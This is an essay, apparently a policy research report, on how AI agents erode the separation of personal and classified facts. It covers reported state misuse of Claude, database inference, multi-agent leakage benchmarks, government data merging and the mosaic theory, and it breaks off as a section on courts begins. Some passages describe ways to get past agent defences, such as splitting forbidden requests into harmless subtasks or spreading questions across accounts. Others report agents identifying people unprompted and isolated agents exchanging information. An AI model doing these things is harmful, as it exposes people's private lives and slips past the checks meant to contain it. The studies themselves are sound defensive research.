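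Fraud has similar economics. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) simulated romance scams, in which a criminal feigns love to get money. Medium-sized models that anyone can download cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human workers in scam centres. The leading companies' models resisted this misuse, and very small models were not capable enough. Lower costs can make it profitable to target people with much smaller savings.

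### What governments and criminals have done

Paleka and colleagues investigated people who had consented, but governments have used similar tools on people without their consent. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) drew wide attention to cases Anthropic had found among its own users. The original document, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

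In Mali, a consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, where an AI assistant helped produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also had Claude rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and suggest people for what they called "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Iranian operators used Claude to build and deploy a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks.

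These officials had more than public facts. A state can order a phone company to hand over its records, so an agent working for the state can combine those records with what people have posted online.

In an earlier case, from February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*). The operators intended to pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

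Criminals and spies have also compiled files on people. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who merged several stolen French data sets, one covering about 400,000 telecom customers, into a searchable service. The same person's online shop sold stolen payment cards together with the owners' personal details and a map of their addresses. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to gather public information and build lists of targets for fraudulent emails. The group also compared hotel guest records with data stolen from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine.

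This evidence comes from the companies whose models the operators used, and each company sees only its own users. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse, so they do not show how common the practice is. Banning the accounts did not necessarily end the work, as the Malian government went on to run its system locally with other models.

Other uses remain plans, tests or warnings. Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform had not yet begun operating. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that goes from a matched face to possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. Huq and Sancho warn in *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* that criminals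 could turn LinkedIn posts into profiles for personalized attacks. They do not report an actual crime of this kind, and they work for a security company, which has a commercial interest in such warnings.

### What was possible before agents

Much of this is not new. Data brokers already sell addresses and phone numbers, and Paleka and colleagues' agent relied partly on commercial databases, so some of its success is due to the companies that had gathered the facts. Governments can buy more advanced products. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* examines a surveillance tool that uses advertising data. Its vendor offers it as an add-on to Tangles, a system for searching social media and the web that has customers in many countries.

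Large states also automated surveillance before language models became widespread. Hussain cites SKYNET, an American programme that analysed the phone metadata of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who might be linked to terrorism. A Chinese system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that the authorities consider a sign of unrest.

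Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That is evidence against the argument that lower costs lead governments to investigate new people, at least in states that already watched large groups. The Chinese religious affairs office may just be doing the same work as before with fewer analysts.

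The argument is stronger for buyers who could not previously afford analysts, and for facts that nobody sells. A broker can supply an address, but no broker lists the overlap between two relationships, because finding it requires reading the posts and comparing the dates. An investigator could have found it, but only if someone cared enough to pay $72 an hour. Mali needed only one consultant to build its system, and the models he used were not Anthropic's most powerful.

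## Do barriers between databases, departments and agents still keep facts apart?

The agent in the volunteer study used sources that anyone could open or pay for. Institutions keep their own records behind logins and limit who can read each part, so that payroll staff cannot read medical files and one ministry cannot browse another's records. Where access is blocked, an AI agent that follows the rules has to stop, as a person would. But many of these divisions let the same person or program read both sides, and they kept facts apart only as long as nobody compared the two.

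### Three tables that each pass the check

Suppose an online shop sells aids for people with disabilities, and three of its departments keep a table each. The details are invented.

| Table | One of its rows | Kept by |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Customer 5518 is Helen Marsh | Customer service |
| Orders | Customer 5518 bought item K-207 | Warehouse |
| Product guide | Item K-207 is for tremor in Parkinson's disease | Product team |

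Accounts contains nothing about health, Orders contains no names, and the product guide contains no customers. Accounts and Orders together connect Helen Marsh to an item code. Orders and the guide together show that some customer probably has the disease. Only someone who reads all three learns that this customer is probably Helen Marsh, though she may have bought the item for her father.

Access control, the part of a computer system that decides who may open what, usually checks one request at a time. If the shop lets an AI assistant read all three tables to answer questions about orders, the system will correctly approve three requests. No table has a column for diagnoses, so the system never receives a request for Helen Marsh's diagnosis that it could refuse.

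*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. If a person's agent has permission to read sources d₁ to dⱼ, and a function f combines their contents into a result r, does that person have permission to know r? The paper describes this problem as unsolved in the general case. Agents make it harder because they can discover new sources while they work, so nobody can list the possible combinations in advance.

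The commercial systems that come closest to checking each of an agent's actions have the same gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. These can restrict which tools an agent uses, but they do not check whether an action is safe given what the agent has already read. An agent may have good reasons to open a confidential file and to send email, and the system will let it do one right after the other.

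### What database designers tried

Computer security researchers knew about this long before AI agents existed. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two problems. The inference problem is that users can work out protected information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem is that a collection can need more protection than any item in it. No one breaks a security mechanism in either case, because the leak follows from what the data mean.

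In one of their examples, a firm may not mind who sees its list of employees or its list of salaries, but it does mind who sees which salary belongs to whom. Careful database design can deal with this kind of case. For instance, the firm could store salaries under employee numbers and restrict the table that matches numbers to names. It would then need to protect only that table, which ordinary access control can do. The shop could restrict Accounts in the same way, although this would fail if Orders also contained delivery addresses.

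Design helps less when sensitivity depends on the number of items, as when one entry in an agency's phone list is harmless but the whole list is secret. Ashby and colleagues called how to enforce limits on such collections effectively a research question.

Many researchers simplified the inference problem by assuming that a user reasons only from the database's contents. Even then, proving that no combination of permitted queries reveals a protected fact is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Ashby and colleagues also warned that a real adversary would use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. A language model has a great deal of all three. If the shop's Orders table had listed "weighted spoon" instead of K-207, an agent would hardly have needed the product guide, because it would already know who uses weighted spoons.

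### The Chinese Wall rule

Financial firms addressed part of the problem by barring analysts who had seen one company's confidential plans from advising its competitors. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a rule that a computer can apply.

The system groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. A new user may open any file. Someone who has opened a file on Oil Company A may read more about that company and about Bank A, but the system will refuse a request for Oil Company B's files. To do this, the system has to record who has read what and check each new request against that record.

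The military systems of the time compared a user's clearance with a file's label and kept no record of which files the user had already read. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's client. The labels don't show whether the analyst has already read a competitor's files, so nobody can tell from them whether the change is safe.

Under this rule, a firm needs at least five analysts to cover a class of five car makers. It may need more because analysts choose freely. If all five pick the same oil company, none of them may read about another oil company.

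Brewer and Nash saw that information can leak through a third file. For example, an analyst could read about Oil Company A and copy a figure into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could see it. Their rule therefore also limits where people may write after reading. AI agents that share a memory or a message channel need the same restriction. Investigators have already found supposedly isolated agents exchanging information.

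The rule applies to the human user, whatever programs that person runs. Otherwise, as Brewer and Nash pointed out, someone could read two competitors' files by opening each with a different program. Today, a user could similarly start a new agent for every table and combine the answers themselves. Keeping a separate access history for each agent would not prevent this. The computer also cannot track what the user has read elsewhere.

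The Chinese Wall would not suit the shop very well, because it works on pairs. If the shop put its three tables in one class, nobody could open more than one, even though any two are fairly harmless together. If it put them in different classes, anyone could read all three. The shop would need a rule that lets a person open any two tables but not the third. According to *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), a researcher named Lin raised a similar objection in 1989, soon after the model appeared. Lin argued that conflicts do not sort neatly into classes, since two people may each have a conflict with a third but none with each other.

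Brewer and Nash let everyone read company data once it was disguised so that nobody could tell which company it described. They assumed that such disguise was possible and set inference aside. The attacks on the Netflix and hospital records make that assumption hard to accept for data about people.

### Questioning several agents in turn

A company can also divide its data by giving each department its own agent, which answers questions from one table and cannot open the others. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests how well this keeps facts apart. In one example, one agent knows which customer number belongs to John, and another knows that this customer bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. A third has insurance claims, which show no heart condition. Someone who asks all three can infer that John is checking himself for undiagnosed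 heart trouble, a fact that none of the company's records contains.

The researchers built 119 scenarios of this type, covering both harmful and harmless conclusions. The attacker was an agent running on Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download. It received a correct plan for reaching each conclusion and put its questions to the other agents one at a time. Each of those agents knew what kind of data the others held but could not see that data.

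When the defending agents also ran on Qwen3-32B and were told only to reason step by step, the attacker reached 68.9% of the harmful conclusions and 68.9% of the harmless ones, so the defenders had not distinguished between them. Both rates were 65.9% when the defenders ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better, letting through 29.5% of the harmful conclusions and 63.6% of the harmless ones.

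Patil and colleagues then tried stronger defences. In one, each defender estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. In another, the defenders shared the questions and answers so far and voted on each new request, which any one of them could block. The ranges below cover the three defending models.

| Defence | Harmful conclusions blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Both right in a pair |
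|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% to 71% | 64% to 69% | 21% to 44% |
| Estimating the questioner's aim | 89% to 97% | 53% to 62% | 49% to 59% |
| Pooled record and a vote | 87% to 90% | 66% to 70% | 53% to 62% |

Estimating the questioner's aim made the agents suspicious of innocent requests, and Gemini's share of completed harmless tasks fell by 13 percentage points. Voting blocked nearly as many leaks without that loss. Even with the best result in the last column, the agents either gave away the secret or failed at the harmless task in 38% of pairs.

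A record of earlier questions, the core of the Chinese Wall, helped only a model that could use it. When the defenders already had a list of sensitive combinations, adding the record raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 76% to 92% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 36% to 30%.

Because the attacker had a ready-made plan, these leakage rates are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary attacker would achieve. But the stronger defences also had an advantage, because they all started with that list. A real company would have to write its own, and could not include combinations with outside data it did not know about. The vote also puts the departments' answers into one shared record, which the separate agents were meant to prevent. An attacker who spread the questions over several accounts might also escape notice, because each account's history would look innocent.

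### Linking people without being asked

The attacker in those tests was trying to get the secret. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people without being asked. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two ten-row tables, one of identified people and one of anonymous records. Exactly one person appears in both.

The tables share five columns, three with broad context and two with rarer details that can single someone out. Each table also has four columns of its own that the task needs, so the agent has a legitimate reason to read both. The researchers discarded any scenario in which an analyst would not plausibly have permission to use both sources. They made 20 pairs of tables in which the shared details were personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds, 20 in which they were times and places, such as visits to a restricted area, and 20 that mixed the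 two.

Each pair came with three different requests, for a total of 180 test cases. In one example, the ordinary request was to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more in the long run. The second was to check whether any of the anonymous reviewers were real buyers. The third was to find the record of a named customer whom the user suspected of posting anonymous reviews to push up ratings. Ko and colleagues counted a case as linked if the agent picked out the right person at any point in the conversation.

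During ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of shared detail. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25% to 50%, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. None of the models refused at this stage, and there was no obvious reason to. The natural way to relate reviews to spending is to match each reviewer with a buyer, so a thorough agent can identify someone as a by-product.

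The models linked far more often when asked to, and they seldom refused. GPT-5 refused most often, in a quarter of cases, when the request named a customer and the shared details were times and places. Its linking rate in those cases was 65%, compared with 90% when the request named nobody. Ko and colleagues suspect that such a request looks more like tracking a person than routine analysis does. Each of these figures comes from only 20 cases, so one or two cases can move it by five or ten points.

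The researchers then repeated the tests with an instruction that told the models not to match records across the tables. It also told them to refuse requests to identify an individual and to offer general statistics instead. These are the linking rates before and after, averaged over the three types of detail:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
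| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a named customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

The instruction worked, but it also made the models complete fewer of their tasks. Claude 4.5's success rate on requests about a named customer fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Some of that drop may be refusals that the instruction required, since the user was asking the agent to identify someone. But GPT-5 followed the same instruction, and its success rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. In ordinary analysis, where privacy matters most because nobody wanted an identification, Claude 4.5's rate fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Most of the loss in usefulness therefore came from how Claude 4.5 handled suspicious requests.

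InferLink is much easier than real linking because the agent has only ten rows to choose from and the tables contain no near-duplicates. The results are better evidence of whether a model tries to link people than of how well it would link them in a database with a million rows.

### Assistants that can read everything their user can

An office worker usually has permission to open far more than she ever reads, such as old project folders, shared calendars and the minutes of other teams' meetings. The facts in them stay apart only through practical obscurity, meaning the effort it takes to find and combine them. An assistant that searches with her permissions can read all of these sources to answer one question.

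To tell whether a barrier denies access or has only worked because nobody looked, a company can check whether one person could read both sides with their existing permissions. If the payroll system refuses an employee's login, it will also refuse an assistant that uses that login. An assistant with its own account and wider permissions can reach data that the employee can't, which weakens a barrier that used to deny access. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) lists such excess permissions among the main ways agents leak data. It also reports that controls on single steps are least effective against leaks that come from combining information.

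*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a leak without an attacker. An employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for the manager. The assistant reads a bank statement with a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for lunch with Jason, a contact card that lists Jason as a recruiter at a competitor, and a search query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It combines these and mentions in the report that the employee may be looking for another job.

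The researchers built 1,000 synthetic cases with this structure, in which no single tool's answer supported the sensitive conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of the cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructing the models to disclose only what the task required barely helped unless they also reasoned before answering, and even then the lowest average rate was 69.8%.

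The 88.6% figure is evidence that models that had put the pieces together rarely withheld the conclusion. It is not the share of real expense reports that would expose someone, because every case contained a secret for the assistant to find. The figure also depends on what counts as a leak. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks in which an assistant had to pass on necessary information and withhold sensitive context. It found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and the more useful assistants often committed more of them. Most such tests examine one kind of system at a time, and Lahjouji and Colaco found none that follows an agent across databases, files, memory and messages under a single privacy policy.

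A malicious user can exploit the same weakness. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that split forbidden requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios.

### Merging government databases

The American government holds tax returns, benefit claims, immigration files and health insurance records in separate systems. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, with many exceptions. Staff may see records in their own agency that they need for their work. An agency may also share records for a "routine use" if it has announced the use and the use is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

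In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, which are unusual because they regulate the combining of records. Before agencies compare their files by computer to check who is entitled to a benefit, they must sign an agreement that states the purpose, legal authority and expected results. A board at each agency must approve the agreement, and the public must be notified. An agency that finds a suspicious match must normally verify it independently and let the person contest it before stopping a payment. These safeguards make sense because matching large files wrongly links many people even when the error rate is low.

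The matching rules mainly cover benefits, debts from benefit programmes, and the records of federal employees. They generally would not cover comparing records to find people to deport, although the Act's broader limits on disclosure might still apply.

The White House's executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (March 2025) treats the separation of databases as a problem to remove. In it, President Trump told agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records and to allow sharing and consolidation between agencies, as far as the law permits. There is a real case for this, because separate databases hide mistakes. For example, an agency can only discover that it is paying a pension to a dead person by comparing the pension roll with a register of deaths.

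Critics say the government has gone much further. In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) call the merging of data unlawful. They say it began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, and continued with agencies that shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against government surveillance. Pell's *Privacy under siege* examines how the Privacy Act applies to the reported plans.

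Some of these disputes have reached the courts. EPIC, a privacy group, sued to block a planned database of US citizens, arguing that it violates the Constitution, the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. According to Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data*, nonprofits asked a federal judge in Brooklyn to stop the health department from giving the Department of Homeland Security the personal details of people who receive financial aid, including their immigration status. The nonprofits' lawyers said the plan had no statutory authority.

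Officials with authority over these databases decided to open them; no agent broke in. A barrier that denies access lasts only as long as officials choose to keep it. Merging databases also changes what protects the people in them. A welfare clerk's login once could not open a tax file, but if the same login opens both, the taxpayer's privacy depends on the clerk choosing not to look. Guariglia and Trujillo (2025), in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, feared a single database that officials could search, perhaps by asking an AI questions.

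The 1988 rules fit such a system badly even where they apply. They assume that agencies plan a comparison between known sets of files and write down its purpose beforehand. When an official asks an agent what the government knows about one man, the official hasn't planned a comparison, and the agent chooses which files to open as it searches.

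## When do unclassified facts become a secret together?

In the United States, officials may classify a collection of facts even if every fact in it is unclassified. This is called classification by compilation.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows unclassified items to be classified together only if they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that they do not reveal individually, and that association itself qualifies as a secret. A file therefore cannot be classified just because it is large. To qualify, the association must be under the government's control and fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. An official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

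The Biden administration planned to revise the classification orders before the end of 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, published in August 2025, still described the 2009 order as governing, and apparently nothing has replaced it since.

### Quist's case against the rule

In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, argued that a collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added something of substance. He reasoned that an adversary who can get the items can also combine them, so classifying the government's copy costs money without protecting anything and leads staff to take classification less seriously.

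His main argument rests on what the Department of Energy's guides call the keystone principle. If a picture is secret and somebody cuts it into a jigsaw, at least one piece must be secret too, or anyone could reassemble the picture. So when unclassified items add up to a secret, somebody made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify the piece that gives the secret away.

Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does, by definition, zero damage to national security, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument is weak because Quist assumes that damage adds up item by item, which his opponents deny. In the example of the two hospitals, each table alone left Alice's diagnosis uncertain, but together they revealed it.

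His better answer is that classifiers must judge each item as if its reader were an expert who knew everything already published on the subject. To such a reader, the item that supplies the last missing fact is harmful by itself. This was a demanding assumption in 1991, when no analyst could have read everything. Agencies should now expect readers like this, since an AI agent can search the published material on a whole subject and compare each new release with it.

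Sometimes no single fact makes a compilation secret. A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 locations was secret, or a list of 499. A 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission addressed a similar problem with shipping and production records, which revealed little individually but could be added up to a secret total. The bulletin instructed classifiers to keep enough records secret that nobody could work out the total from the rest. The silos would need the same treatment, so classifiers would have to choose in advance which locations to keep secret.

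### Why the experts disagreed

Some of the disagreement is about words. Quist distinguished compilations from associations, in which one fact is secret only because of its link to another. An ordinary metal may be unclassified, for example, while its use in a particular weapon is secret. Nearly everyone accepts that officials may classify an association. Quist thought that many supposed compilations were really associations, and he read the courts' decisions in the same way.

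Quist also suspected that the Defense Department favoured the compilation rule because its staff classified each paragraph separately. They could easily miss what two paragraphs revealed together, so they needed a special rule to catch it. The Energy Department judged each of its nuclear documents as a whole. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified.

In 1956 a Defense Department committee chaired by Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, called classifying collections of unclassified information an attempt "to do the impossible". The practice continued, and in July 2008 the Navy told its classifiers to consider it more often because of the volume of data on its networks. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instruction, warned that the practice is prone to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

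### What compiling costs

Quist considered one exception to his rule. A government sometimes classifies facts that an adversary could discover anyway, so that the adversary has to spend people and money discovering them. Scientific measurements can be classified for this reason if repeating them would take a great deal of work. During the Manhattan Project, officials used 15 person-years as a guideline when considering what to declassify. By analogy, a government could classify a compilation if an adversary would need about as much effort to produce its own.

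Quist rejected the exception, arguing that a clerk can compile a list but repeating scientific measurements takes scientists. He also pointed out that most American courts refused to grant copyright for labour alone.

Officials and judges have nevertheless relied on the effort that compiling takes. In the early 1980s a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation listed a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release, partly because different people could have requested the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. In 1982 the appeals court sided with the Army, accepting that the full set showed the Army's combat potential and deferring to the Army on its own regulation.

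That reply concerned people filing requests with a single office. If the facts are already online, nobody has to request them, and the remaining obstacle is the labour of compiling them. The guideline's fifteen person-years is about 30,000 hours. At the rates in Paleka and colleagues' volunteer study, that much work would cost $2.16 million if investigators did it and about $100,000 if an agent did. For an adversary using an agent to face the original cost, the guideline would have to rise to more than 300 person-years. These figures show only the scale of the change, because finding facts about people may be easier than compiling technical data, and the agent's rate depends on the volunteers' guess at how long a person would need.

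Agents also undermine Quist's reason for rejecting the exception. He thought compiling needed little skill, and he treated a collection differently if an expert had chosen the reliable items or commented on them, because the comments themselves could be secret. An agent can do some of this expert work too, by rejecting doubtful sources and drawing conclusions from the rest. Because an adversary can now get both the compiling and part of the expert judgement cheaply, the labour and skill that a compilation once required are not a good measure of what it would cost an adversary to make.

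### The mosaic argument in court

Lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the claim that individually harmless pieces of information can be harmful as a collection. Governments have used this theory mainly to persuade judges not to second-guess officials about what to keep secret. American courts also use the term for a separate argument about police surveillance.

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the government tried to stop Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, from publishing secrets he had learned at work. The appeals court upheld an order that he submit his writing for review. It reasoned that judges were poorly placed to assess a single item, because what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter greatly to someone who knows the context.

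The mosaic image comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages. The government refused to confirm or deny that it had intercepted any particular person's messages, and the court agreed that even a confirmation or denial could help a foreign intelligence service work out which communications the United States was monitoring. The court described modern intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

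The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters had asked which institutions and researchers took part in MKULTRA, the CIA's secret research on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold even the names of universities, because a knowledgeable observer who learned where the work was done might deduce who did it. The same kind of linkage identified scientists in the Anthropic interviews from descriptions of their projects.

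*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) went further because it protected information that was not classified. Civil liberties groups had asked for the names of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Detainees were free to identify themselves, but the government argued that a complete list would show al-Qaeda how the investigation was going. Two of the three appeals judges agreed and let the government withhold the names under an exemption for law enforcement records. The third objected that the government had explained the danger too vaguely.

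Judges have not always accepted the mosaic argument. In 2002 another appeals court refused to let the government close all immigration hearings in cases linked to the attacks, partly because the argument seemed able to justify closing almost any proceeding. In 1978 a trial judge let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of the titles of its policy studies, including the unclassified ones, but left open a later request for the titles in scrambled order. Scrambling would protect less today, since an agent could probably restore much of the order by comparing the titles with the news of those years.

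### Can anyone test a mosaic claim?

The legal scholar David Pozen published the best-known criticism of the mosaic theory, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that the theory was essentially valid but objected to how agencies used it and how readily judges deferred to them, especially after the 2001 attacks. An agency can claim that a harmless item might help an unnamed adversary, who may hold other unnamed items, infer something the agency will not describe. No evidence could disprove such a claim, and an agency could make it about any document. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely.

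The government's best answer is that giving proof would cause the harm it is trying to prevent. To show that an item completes a picture, an agency must describe the picture and say which pieces the adversary already has. A judge can read the explanation in private, which partly solves this problem, but may lack the background to evaluate it. A wrongful release is also harder to correct than a wrongful refusal, because a court can still order a release later but nobody can take back a published list.

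These are good reasons for judges to be cautious, but weaker reasons to accept an untested claim, and agents make testing easier. Inside a secure network, an agency could give a capable agent everything already public and ask it to infer the secret, then repeat the test with the disputed document added. If the agent succeeds both times, the document adds little. If it succeeds only with the document, the agency has specific evidence to show the judge. If it fails both times, the result is less conclusive, because a foreign service may hold stolen files or use a better model next year.

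### What lies under the black boxes

*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) applied the mosaic worry to language models. Adam Klein, who favours openness, had chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency that reviews surveillance programmes. Officials hoped models would speed up declassification, and the State Department had already used them to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. Klein pointed out that China and Russia could use models on the released documents.

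When American agencies release part of a secret document, they usually cover the rest with black boxes. The surrounding sentences remain, and the size of a box shows roughly how long the hidden text is. Language models are trained to predict text from its context, which is close to the task of filling these gaps. A model might propose the most likely phrases, and an analyst would discard the poor ones. This could be useful even if only a few guesses were right.

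A model could also look for patterns across thousands of releases, whereas until now an adversary had to choose which documents its few specialists on America would study. Officials may describe one kind of technology with certain harmless adjectives, or habitually hide certain kinds of detail, without noticing. An adversary with stolen files could compare them with the redacted versions and learn what American reviewers tend to conceal. The same comparison works when an agency releases a document twice and hides less the second time.

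Klein's proposals were modest:

- **Expectations.** Congress should hold hearings on the risk, since agencies will have to explain any change in how they declassify.
- **Testing.** Agencies should attack their own proposed releases with models, using the kinds of data an adversary would have.
- **Redaction.** In new documents, agencies could replace each hidden passage with a short general description in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. This conceals the length of the original. Klein wanted the document's own author to write the description, so that readers could trust it.

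He also discussed releasing much less, for example by publishing summaries instead of documents. He thought summaries would inspire little trust and called a dramatic cut in transparency deeply misguided.

Brackets remove one clue but leave the surrounding sentences. They also cannot help with older records, which make up most of what the 25-year declassification reviews release. Testing is the most valuable of the proposals, because without it nobody knows how far the other two need to go.

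### What has happened since

Klein reasoned from how models work and gave no measurements. Later official documents on AI and classification do not report how well an agent can infer real classified facts. Such a test is hard to publish because grading the answers would confirm the secrets. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments on named people and redacted interviews, but a weapons programme leaves different traces than a person's affair does.

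Officials had taken the risk seriously before Klein wrote. In February 2024 Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said he could "theorize pretty confidently" that unclassified data could add up to classified information. His examples, in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, were operational details that together show where a unit will be and when, and maintenance manuals. He said the problem existed before language models, but that they had made it faster and larger. He also doubted that anyone could trust information a model presented as secret. His team was then writing guidance on this.

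Most of the visible work since then concerns using AI to classify and declassify information. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes tests of AI models on real data and a CIA demonstration of tools that speed up its reviews. The board's account of the year does not mention adversaries' models.

In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of ACME, a set of AI tools the Air Force developed for classifying information. The pilot will begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If it works, ACME is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The department's paper backlog is about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin, an analyst at the Center for a New American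 Security, supported using automation to reduce misclassification but warned that faster release could let adversaries piece together more secrets. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (2026) records that members discussed a briefing on ACME but doesn't give their conclusions.

Faster review may also help, because software could compare each proposed release with everything already published, while a person cannot remember the whole archive. Quist expected a classifier to make this comparison. It is not public whether ACME will do so.

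### Release less or classify less?

If agents can assemble secrets from harmless documents, agencies could respond by publishing fewer documents. The case for caution is stronger because the order rarely allows officials to reverse a release. They may reclassify a published document only if the head of the agency approves it in writing, disclosure would do significant and demonstrable damage, and they can recover the information without drawing attention to it.

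Withholding records broadly would hide a lot of harmless information to protect a small amount that is sensitive. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to exempt all its "controlled unclassified information" from the Freedom of Information Act, which could cover hundreds of millions of records. The mosaic theory could justify withholding every one of them, because any record might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues that the classification system already produces too many secrets. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million decisions to classify material on the basis of earlier decisions. The Obama administration's order on classification tells officials not to classify information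 if they have significant doubt about the need.

The opposite response is to stop classifying collections that anyone can now compile. If every item is public, classifying the government's compilation mainly obstructs its own staff, its allies and the public, because a foreign intelligence service can use its own agent to compile the same facts. Quist's 1991 argument is stronger now because he had to assume that adversaries would make the effort, and agents reduce that effort.

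An official compilation still confirms to an adversary that the items are right and that none is missing, which the adversary's own version cannot do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance accounted for this by allowing officials to classify the fact that a collection is complete. Almost every volunteer who checked an agent's dossier found an error, so an adversary that had compiled its own list of 168 readiness ratings would benefit from knowing which were wrong. This is a reason to keep some official lists secret, mainly those where a few errors in the adversary's version would mislead it about something important.

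For most collections of public facts, though, classifying less is the better policy. Secrecy does more good earlier, when an agency can still withhold the item that would reveal the rest. The two responses therefore conflict less than they seem to, since one applies to facts that are already public and the other to facts that are not. Agencies can choose sensibly what to withhold only if they test releases as Klein proposed. Even then, they control only part of the material, because much of what reveals where a unit is going may come from soldiers' families, contractors and local newspapers, and no classification rule applies to them.

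## When do courts treat the gathering of public facts as an intrusion?

Courts in the United States and Europe have sometimes accepted that piecing together a private person's life from open sources can be an intrusion, even though anyone was free to look up each fact. Their reasons mostly depend on how hard such gathering used to be.

### The rap sheet and the results page

In the late 1970s a television journalist asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI compiled such records, known as rap sheets, from reports by police forces across the country and held them on more than 24 million people. Most of the entries were already public somewhere, so the journalist argued that they could not be private.

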